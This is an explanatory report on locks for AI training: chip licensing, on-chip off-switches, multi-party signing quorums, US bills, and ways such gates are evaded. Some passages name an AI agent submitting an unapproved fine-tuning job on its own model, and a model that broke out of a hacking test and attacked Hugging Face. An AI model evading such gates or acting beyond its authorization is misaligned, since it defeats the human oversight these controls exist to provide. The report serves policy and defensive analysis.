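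An administrator who controls the scheduler is the hardest person to guard against. That person could get around the check without forging a signature by installing a version that lacks it, adding a new key to the list of keyholders, or logging in to the machines and starting the job by hand. Google partly protects against this by requiring a review for policy changes, as it does for any other code change. Borg's controller also gives each job that passes the check a cryptographic credential, and other services release sensitive data only to jobs with the right one, so someone who started a job by hand would have processors but not that data.

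An AI company could do the same by encrypting its saved models and releasing the decryption key only to a run with enough signatures. This would prevent unauthorized fine-tuning of those models, as long as the administrator did not also control the service that holds the keys. It would not prevent an unauthorized run that trains a new model from scratch on outside data, because that run needs nothing from the company except its chips. Preventing that would require chips that do not work without authorization.

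## Chips that need a licence to compute

An administrator who controls a scheduler can switch off its checks, and a thief can avoid them by moving the chips to another building. A lock inside the chip would cover both cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence.

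A kill switch stops a machine when someone sends a signal, while a chip that needs a licence stops when no message arrives. US policymakers have recently proposed requiring kill switches for AI, and some proposals would let officials order their use (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a hardware module that disables or slows AI chips when an outside monitor sends it an authenticated message. Nvidia's Sentry, also built in hardware, can reportedly quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Whoever holds a chip can keep a stop signal from reaching it, but blocking messages to a chip that needs a licence would not keep it running.

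### Counting clock cycles

The simplest design, offline licensing, needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed adding it to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The manufacturer could then send it to chips it had already sold. Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100, then a leading AI chip, already had the necessary security features.

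A licence in this design is a small file. It names one chip, has a licence number and permits a stated number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it. When the chip starts up, or has used up its last licence, the firmware goes through these steps:

1. It compares the device number in the licence with the chip's own.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
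3. It checks that the allowance makes sense, for example that it is not negative.
4. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
5. It stores the licence number permanently, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work.
6. It subtracts clock cycles as they pass, and halts the chip at zero until it finds another valid licence.

The device number prevents one licence from running thousands of chips, and the rising licence number prevents the same file from running one chip indefinitely. The rising number serves the same purpose as a nonce but doesn't require the chip to contact anyone, so an owner can carry licences on a memory stick into a data centre with no network connection.

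Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track how long a chip is in use, which is easy to write rules about. The firmware would also be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, since it wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

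The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, in memory that its owner can't rewrite. One option is a row of one-way fuses, which chips already use to block old firmware, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence lasted a week and used one fuse, five years of continuous work would need about 260. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but it would then take longer to stop a chip. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start-up for the regulator to sign. It would then need no permanent memory, but it would have to contact the regulator every time the power failed.

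Owners could also save up licences, so if a regulator stopped issuing them in an emergency, the chips could keep computing until the stock ran out. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator could ask for an attestation (a signed report from the chip on its own state) showing that the chip has used the earlier ones.

### A month's run, in licences

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The company has 100,000 chips, each running at 1.7 billion clock cycles a second and doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations in that time. In Petrie's example, a licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles.

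- Length of the run: 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- Length of one licence: 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) = 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

Each chip needs five licences, so the regulator signs half a million of them. It gets a chance to stop the run every 6.8 days, much as reviewers would if a scheduler required renewals. The last chance is of little use, because the first four licences last 27 days, and by then the company has saved a model that is 94 per cent trained.

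None of those half a million files mentions the run. They authorize chip time, and the same licences would let the chips simulate the weather, answer customers' questions with an old model, or train five separate models of 2 × 10²⁵ operations each. Petrie would let the regulator ask applicants what they want the chips for, but the firmware cannot compare the answer with what the chips then do.

This matters a great deal for the fine-tuning job that an AI agent submitted at two in the morning. The job needed 500 chips for eight hours, about 5 per cent of a 6.8-day licence. If the company had licensed those chips for its ordinary research, the job would start at once with no new authorization. Shorter licences wouldn't help much, because the regulator would keep renewing them for the legitimate work on the same cluster. Licences for chip time defend well against theft and smuggling, and they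 give a government a way to halt everybody at once. But they do almost nothing to stop an unapproved run inside a licensed company, which is the case the red lines on self-improvement are about.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

If firmware alone decides whether a chip may compute, anyone who defeats that one check has an unrestricted chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the decision over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does so only while it has an allowance.

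Every block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, who signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block verifies the signature, raises its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. The circuit that verifies signatures takes up most of the block. A compact version has about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, which keeps a block under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

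The scheme would fail if a block generated a nonce for which the owner already held a licence. Petrie puts the chance of that at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But the inputs in the paper's footnote are 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, and they give a tenth of that count:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶

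Petrie's area estimate uses 10,000 blocks per chip, which gives 36.5 trillion nonces and makes the published probability correct. That probability is the chance that one new nonce matches an old one. The chance that any two of the 36.5 trillion ever match is much higher, at about 2 in a trillion, but still negligible. A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger, since it might produce only a small range of numbers. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a counter instead.

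The number of signatures is a bigger practical problem. If each block needed two licences a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks, would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Weekly licences would cut that to about 1,700 a second. People can't approve that many individually, so they would have to approve a rule, for instance that a given cluster may run until Friday, and have a server sign the licences. Whoever controlled the server's private key could then unlock every chip without tampering with the blocks.

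Petrie acknowledges that sending the nonces out may also worry the owners of isolated data centres. Each nonce is 16 bytes, so the same cluster would send out 16 gigabytes at every renewal. All of it would look random, just like encrypted stolen data.

A network failure would eventually stop chips that their owner was entitled to use. To deal with this, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, sending nonces and licences by satellite or on a storage device. The licences permit time on a chip, and Petrie mentions licences for particular models or workloads only as future work.

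### A signature for one run

A lock on a single training run would need access to the computation itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. Any attempt to open the enclosure would trip a sensor, erasing the secret keys inside and, optionally, blowing microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The most advanced permissive action links likewise disable a weapon if someone tampers with it.

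The guarantee processor can examine the chip's work, so its rules can depend on what the chip is computing. It could let the chip run freely but require a licence for training above a certain size. It could also block certain types of training run unless one or more authorities had signed for that specific run, which would be a full approval gate. The signers might be one government or a majority of several.

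To measure a training run, each processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. Other processors would add up the receipts as they combined the results. In the example above, each of the 100,000 chips contributes 10²¹ operations, so the receipts for the finished model total 10²⁶. To keep the details of the training private, the processors could report only that the total was below some limit.

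Receipts count operations from the random weights at the start of training, so a fine-tuned model's total includes the operations used to train its base model. This could catch the agent's job at two in the morning, which by itself takes only about 6 × 10²¹ operations, far below any likely threshold. If the base model took 10²⁶ operations and the rules required a signature above 10²⁵, the job would be over the limit from its first step, and the guarantee processors would block it unless it had one.

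Petrie and colleagues describe licences for a specific run in only two sentences, which leave out much of the design. The authorities could presumably sign the same fields as in a scheduler's run request, and the guarantee processors could compare the hashes with the files they load. Getting 100,000 processors to agree on a running total is harder, because each one monitors only its own chip. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much speed a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor.

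The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already listed limits on the size of training runs and unexpired licences for computations of a certain size. David Dalrymple, one of the four people behind the 2025 report, originally had a more ambitious vision, in which chips would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves. They would have no software bugs and resist all tampering, and no authority would need to know who owned them. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought key parts of this were probably infeasible. Engineers can't yet define "safe" precisely enough for a processor to test it, and nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who has the chips and where.

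Even if the hardware worked perfectly, it could not control everything. A search for software vulnerabilities is the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer might build one large system out of smaller models that each stay under the limit. They think this would make the system less capable, and they would lower the limits to account for this workaround.

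Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose licence had lapsed could still do a fallback set of permitted work, such as computing on small clusters or running models that authorities have already declared safe. A late signature would then harm the owner much less, and the authority would have less power over owners it disliked. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the fallback rules, so a loophole in them might last as long as the chips.

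### From paper to silicon

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware, based on published work. The ratings closest to licensing and approval are these:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Legal licensing that relies on developers' reports | Deployable now |
| Cryptographic licensing built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| The same, secure enough for governance against hostile owners | Requires research and development |
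| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires research and development |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires research and development |
| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that engineers could build a mechanism without basic research, and "requires research and development" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari reports that neither the security blocks nor the flexible guarantees had been built into a fabricated chip, so neither had been tested against physical attack. An H100 contains counters for its operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Joint control, the closest equivalent to a two-person rule for AI training, received the lowest rating. It has no prototype,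 and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. Hardware locks would reach only new chips, though these quickly outnumber the old ones. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would provide only a tenth of the total after 33 months. But most of those older chips would still work, and 100,000 of them could complete the example run in 29 days.

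Ansari wrote that the encrypted, verifiable computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once. Nvidia later announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts all traffic among the 72 AI chips in a rack. Flexible guarantees would also need to encrypt and authenticate data between chips, but on a larger scale, since the example run would fill nearly 1,400 such racks.

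Strong physical protection is less advanced. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a tamper-resistant module around a full AI processor as an end goal, and the module it describes would only run finished models. It also notes that current standards for tamper resistance, such as the American FIPS 140-3, were not explicitly designed to withstand attacks by states.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a working approval gate in hardware, though it is very small. The gate is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It sits between an ordinary processor and an accelerator that multiplies matrices, the basic arithmetic of a neural network. A separate board approves each multiplication by encrypting the complete list of instructions for it, along with a sequence number. The gate verifies the whole job and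 marks the approval as used before it passes any instructions to the accelerator.

In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 12,600 that El-Hadedy had altered and all 2,100 that had already run once. The check added about 10 microseconds to each job, or 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of the job's running time.

El-Hadedy also simulated gates that check each instruction separately. In 8,000 of 11,000 attempts, combining the first part of one approved job with the rest of another started a job that nobody had approved. A gate that checked whole jobs blocked all of these combinations. Similarly, a scheduler would need to check that reviewers had approved the code and the data list together, even if each had a valid signature.

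El-Hadedy's gate is still far from a gate on training. Running the model once took 210 separate jobs, so the approving board has to work without a person. The approval fixes where the accelerator reads its data and how much it processes, but someone could replace the data stored there. El-Hadedy also doesn't study physical attacks, and assumes that hostile software can't reset or reconfigure the chip.

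### Flaws that nobody can repair

A lock on a chip has to survive for years in the hands of the person it restrains. Critics of on-chip controls argue that such locks will probably have flaws, some of them impossible to repair. The record of similar technology supports them. Ansari recounts a series of successful attacks on Intel's SGX, which was meant to keep data secret even from a computer's owner. An abstract for a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) adds that the usual protections have limits when an adversary has unlimited time to analyse and modify the hardware.

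A stolen key could permanently compromise Petrie's security blocks. The manufacturer wires the authorizer's public key into the chip so that the owner can't replace it, but this means the manufacturer can't replace it either. If someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that public key will accept forged licences for as long as it works. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, which would make theft harder, and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. The chips in an affected batch still couldn't be repaired.

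A manufacturer can correct flawed firmware, but an owner who prefers the flawed version can decline the update. Petrie warned in 2024 that such an owner could exploit a single bad release indefinitely. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. This would stop owners from keeping a flawed version indefinitely, but anyone who could sign a false update would control every chip that accepted it.

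NVIDIA objects to hardware kill switches because it considers them single points of failure. It compares them to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the American government access to encrypted communications, and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA is not a neutral judge, since it would have to build the locks and sell the chips that contained them. Its criticism applies well to a signing key or a single piece of firmware, but less well to thousands of independent blocks, which Petrie designed to avoid this problem.

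In most computer security the attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because a chip with some of its essential circuits still locked gives wrong results. Suppose an attack works on 99.9 per cent of blocks, each independently of the others. The chance that it works on all 10,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000 for each chip. If the attack works on 99.99 per cent of blocks, the chance rises to 37 per cent, so the protection depends on attacks being at least slightly unreliable. It also depends on the blocks failing independently, and a mistake in the design would be present in all of them. Petrie's answer is to mix several designs on each chip, including some with different kinds of cryptography and some with none. An error in one design would then leave the others locked.

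Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that can withstand attacks through its power supply or electrical emissions. The problem seems fixable. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5 per cent of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 blocks would take up the original 0.5 per cent.

Redundancy would also make chips break more often for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a given year, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail annually for that reason alone, or 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. The failure rate is invented to show how reliable the blocks would have to be. Governments faced the same conflict between "always" and "never" when they put locks on nuclear weapons.

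Ansari offers the other reply to the critics, arguing that a lock need only be tamper-evident. Ansari separates three kinds of attacker. Companies avoiding fees or reports would mostly look for weak firmware or logical errors, which existing security methods can address. Well-funded criminals could attack some chips physically. States could alter almost any individual chip but would find it uneconomic to alter thousands, so the worse danger from them is a backdoor added during design or manufacture. Ansari recommends tamper evidence mainly against states, with nuclear inspections as the model. CNAS likewise thought moderate security could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

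Sampling works well here because a large run needs many chips. If a company had altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had altered 10,000, they would need to examine only 29 for the same chance. This assumes that the inspectors recognise tampering and that the company shows them all its chips.

Inspectors may find no trace on the chip of an attack that exploits an error in the logic. The example training run takes 29 days, so inspectors who came once a quarter would often arrive after the model was finished.

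One way to avoid permanent flaws is to put the equipment outside the chip, where people can replace it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic using established or readily available parts, such as optical splitters and programmable network cards. They expect the main difficulties to be guarding the equipment and having experts try to break it. But the gateway would only keep a record while the training run went ahead.

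## Who should hold the keys

An approval gate opens for anyone who can produce the right signatures. If only a company's managers can sign, the gate enforces the company's decisions, and a regulator or rival government has little reason to rely on it. If only one government can sign, everyone who buys the chips depends on that government's goodwill. Dividing the keys among several parties reduces both problems, but the parties then need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and someone has to decide how many of them must agree.

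### Votes and vetoes

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues suggested splitting the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs among several parties, or giving it to a third party. Modified AI chips would start a workload only after every party had signed it. The same rule could cover large jobs that use finished models. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

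A permissive action link (PAL) checks a code, and one person who knows the whole code can enter it. It is therefore not quite right to cite PALs as a precedent by describing them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon. Some early mechanical locks let two people hold half a code each, but the requirement for several people comes mostly from the two-person rule and the Minuteman launch votes. All of those people also answered to one government. A closer precedent is the missiles in Europe that took one key from an American custodian and another from an allied officer, since the two keyholders could have had different orders.

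Each party would presumably sign the same run request, which a scheduler can check. Sastry and colleagues discuss both votes and vetoes, which differ in what happens when a party doesn't respond. A run that needs votes can't start until enough parties have signed. If the parties have only a veto, the run could start after a set time unless somebody objects, much as a lone Minuteman launch vote takes effect when the timer runs out. Vetoes are less work for busy officials, but an official who never opens the request in effect approves it.

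Sastry and colleagues name government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible keyholders, and say that keyholders should have an incentive to assess the risk accurately. Few candidates fully meet that condition. The company knows the most about the training run but wants it to go ahead. Its regulator has a public mandate but may not employ enough people who can read the code, and the company can lobby it. An auditor may have the expertise but would not want to lose the company as a client. Another state is independent of all three but might refuse approval only because its own AI companies are behind.

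The proposal would stop a reckless developer from acting alone. But as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, it would also give every party with a veto enormous power over technical progress, and well-intentioned vetoes have sometimes blocked the goals they were meant to serve.

A single international body could issue licences instead. It could hold one private key and vote internally on each application, but the chip would then check only one signature, and whoever controlled the signing server could skip the vote. Alternatively, each member state could keep its own key and the chip could count signatures. The hardware design that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published in 2025 allows for this, since its signers could be a majority of several governments. Separate keys are harder to subvert, but whenever a state joined or left, somebody would have to change the list of keys on every chip.

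Cloud providers could run a more modest approval gate without new chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which providers cap a customer's computing and release more only when the customer meets a condition, such as submitting an audit of its model. They would have regulators set the conditions, because a provider earns money from every job it approves. The scheme would not cover a developer that owns its data centres.

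### What the signers need to know

A hash identifies a piece of code exactly but doesn't help a signer judge whether a training run is dangerous. For that, the signer needs to know roughly what the developer is training the model to do, how capable the starting model already is, how much computing the run will use and what will contain the model if it misbehaves. Companies guard much of this information. Sastry and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep even the amount of computing secret, and that regulators might ask for details that only a few of a developer's own employees know. A leak could show a competitor or a rival state how much it would have to spend to catch up.

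The compute cap is therefore awkward, because it is the easiest field for a machine to enforce but one of those a company would least like foreign officials to read. The request could show the signers a range, such as "between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations", and give the exact figure only to the scheduler.

Different signers could also see different information. An auditor working on the company's premises could read the code and the data list, then sign a statement that a short summary describes them fairly. The regulator and the foreign governments would read only the summary, so their judgements would all rest on one auditor. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the auditor is corrupt or has been fooled, a dangerous run will get a reassuring summary 5 per cent of the time, and adding more honest readers of the summary will not help. Requiring two auditors, each chosen by a different party,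 would reduce this to 0.25 per cent if they failed independently, but it would also show the company's secrets to more people.

Sastry and colleagues suggest looking into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a run stays under a cap, or that the data list omits a certain file. It could not show that the finished model will be safe, so the signers would still need to read an argument and decide for themselves.

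### How many signatures

Suppose there are n keyholders and a run needs k signatures, so the quorum is k of n. Let p be the chance that someone has captured a given keyholder, by bribery or pressure for example, so that it will sign a request it ought to refuse. If captures are independent, the chance of a wrongful approval is

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. For two of three, with p at 5 per cent, this gives

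3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent. The same formula gives availability, the chance that enough keyholders are there to sign a legitimate request, if p is replaced by the chance that a keyholder is reachable. The table assumes that each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of capture and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable.

| Quorum | Wrongful approval | Availability | Wrongful approval if one keyholder always signs | Availability if one key is lost |
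|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 9.8% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 86% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 97.7% | 0.05% | 81% |

With three keyholders, requiring all of them to approve almost rules out a wrongful approval, but one legitimate request in seven is blocked because a keyholder is missing. If only two need to approve, enough keyholders are nearly always available, but wrongful approvals are 58 times as frequent. Having five keyholders eases this trade-off. Requiring three of five is better than two of three for both availability and preventing wrongful approvals, and requiring four of five is better than three of three for both.

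A company that applies for a training run will always sign its own request, so the fourth column applies whenever the applicant's signature counts towards the quorum. Under a two-of-three rule among a company, a regulator and an auditor, the company needs only one of the other two to agree, and wrongful approvals happen 9.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate for a regulator deciding alone. The company should still sign so that somebody there is answerable for the request, but its signature shouldn't count towards the quorum.

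Low availability matters less when a run can wait. Suppose that each keyholder is unreachable on 5 per cent of days, independently of the other keyholders and of previous days, and that signatures stay valid overnight. There is a 99.3 per cent chance (0.9975³) that all three keyholders will have signed by the end of the second day, the same as the chance that at least two will sign on the first. Companies plan large runs long in advance, so requiring unanimity would delay them less than the 86 per cent chance of getting all three signatures on the first day suggests. But waiting doesn't help if a keyholder refuses for bad reasons. If each of the three has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing that, a unanimity rule will block 14 per cent of legitimate runs.

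These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that one event captures all of them at once, perhaps a law that compels every signer in the country or a flaw in the brand of security key they all use. The rate of wrongful approvals would then be about 1.1 per cent under three of five and 1 per cent under four of five, and no stricter quorum could bring it below 1 per cent. Two keyholders who shared no such weakness, and who both had to sign, would lower the rate to 0.25 per cent. Five agencies of one government would be a poor substitute for two such keyholders.

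### Objections from governments and chip makers

Foreign governments already suspect that American chips contain backdoors. In 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its AI chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). In July 2026 Beijing denounced proposed American export controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A chip that needed an American signature to train a model would give other countries a much better reason to object, and a reason to build their own chips.

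Sharing the keys solves part of this problem. If approval takes three of five keys, no state holding one key can block or approve a run alone. It can still be outvoted, but giving it the final say over runs on its own territory would exempt it from the gate. Limiting what a refusal can stop would help. If the gate covers only the start of very large training runs, a hostile majority could hold up a country's next AI model but could not turn off the chips in its hospitals. I expect governments would accept this sort of arrangement only if their rivals were bound by the same rule.

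Keyholders could also abuse their power or use it clumsily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a way around one model's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Sastry and colleagues warn of worse, including companies using a regulator against their competitors and governments using control over computing to suppress dissent. They recommend both substantive and procedural safeguards. For a training gate, these could include published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. Keyholders could also be required to sign and log each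 refusal with reasons, so that the applicant has a record to show a court.

Signatures, like licences, can reach an isolated data centre on a memory stick. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because governments are unlikely to show military training runs to foreign signers. Exempting those runs would leave out some of the most dangerous ones. A quorum drawn from separate branches of the same government would be better than nothing. A capped override like the one for schedulers would be enough for emergencies. Training rarely poses the always/never dilemma as sharply as nuclear weapons do, because few runs would become useless if they were delayed by a day.

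Keyholders can also lose keys or have them stolen. A thief with one key is equivalent to a keyholder who always signs, so requiring three of five signatures tolerates a theft much better than requiring two of three. Somebody must be able to replace a missing key, and anyone who can add keys to the list can approve anything. The natural rule is to require as many signatures for changing the list as for starting a run. But if all three of three keyholders must sign, that rule fails the first time a key goes missing, because the two remaining keyholders cannot authorize a replacement. They would need a spare key, which a thief could also steal.

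The best-known opposition from a chip maker is NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. It also lists uses of NVIDIA's chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. NVIDIA accepts software that tracks or disables a device as long as the user controls the software and can decline it.

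Much of the statement concerns hidden controls that act without the owner's knowledge. Buyers would know about an approval gate, and a gate on large training runs would not affect a medical scanner. The parking brake comparison is harder to answer, because a gate does let someone else decide, and it would not restrain an owner who could decline it. The case for a gate has to be that very large training runs, unlike most uses of a chip, put other people at risk.

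Nvidia has since become somewhat more open to tracking its chips, though knowing a chip's location is far from controlling what it computes. The company privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement the location checks in a pending bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though Foster said it never put this in writing. The industry association that includes Nvidia had called the same checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

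### What Congress has considered

The Chip Security Act, the bill Foster was discussing, is close to becoming law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not released the final text of this one.

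*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip or a periodic inspection of the building where the chip is kept. Companies would have to report when a mechanism failed to rule out diversion, or when there was evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years to become compulsory, and the department could choose not to require them at all. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

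None of this requires anyone to get permission to train a model. The owner of a chip that is where it should be can use it to train any model, and the bill does not cover chips that stay in the United States. But the bill could help in setting up an approval gate later. The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and an international licensing body would need such a record to know which chips its licences had to cover.

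The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills attached alongside it, comes closer to prior authorization. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Those licences would take effect unless Congress blocked them. The veto would apply to the sale of chips, and buyers would need no further approval to train AI with them.

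Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as including a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call reports that the bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

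Unlike an approval gate, the bipartisan kill-switch bill would let a model run until somebody ordered it to stop, and the government could act only after an incident. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Days before the bill was introduced, an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking abilities and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Depending on how regulators read the exemption, it might have covered that attack.

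An earlier bill before the U.S. Senate would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system commercially unless the developer had first met certain obligations. It would impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation and set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. But because the prohibition begins at deployment, an AI agent could fine-tune a copy of its own model without violating it. If the company kept the new model for internal use, it might never need the government's approval.

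## How authorization gates have been evaded outside the nuclear field

A gate is only useful if people can't easily get around it, however the keys are divided. If Bruce Blair is right about the Minuteman codes, that lock was useless because every crew knew the combination. Gates in other fields have failed in less obvious ways. Honest keyholders have signed something they never saw, and a manufacturer has published software that disabled the manufacturer's own lock. Smugglers have moved controlled goods beyond the authorities' reach, and bank customers have split transactions into amounts too small to report.

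### Signers who approved a disguised transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept customers' money in a "cold" wallet, which stays disconnected from the internet. Several employees had to sign before money could be moved out. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the minimum at three, and *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (Curvegrid, 2025) reports that six people could sign. Employees read and approved each transaction through Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application. This arrangement closely resembles a scheduler that waits for a quorum of reviewers.

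On 21 February 2025, three Bybit employees signed over control of the company's cold wallet while approving what looked like a routine transfer to an internet-connected wallet. The thieves emptied the cold wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks (less than three minutes), according to Curvegrid. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion and notes that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

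Two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the break-in to Safe{Wallet}'s systems rather than Bybit's, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. The attackers had taken over a developer's computer and altered the page that signers saw. Investigators quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) found that the altered page went live on 19 February and did nothing unusual until Bybit's next transaction two days later. It then showed signers the routine transfer while sending them a different transaction to sign.

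In the Bybit hack, the wallet correctly counted three genuine signatures. But all the signers relied on the same compromised page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. Requiring more signers would not have helped, because the same page could have deceived them too.

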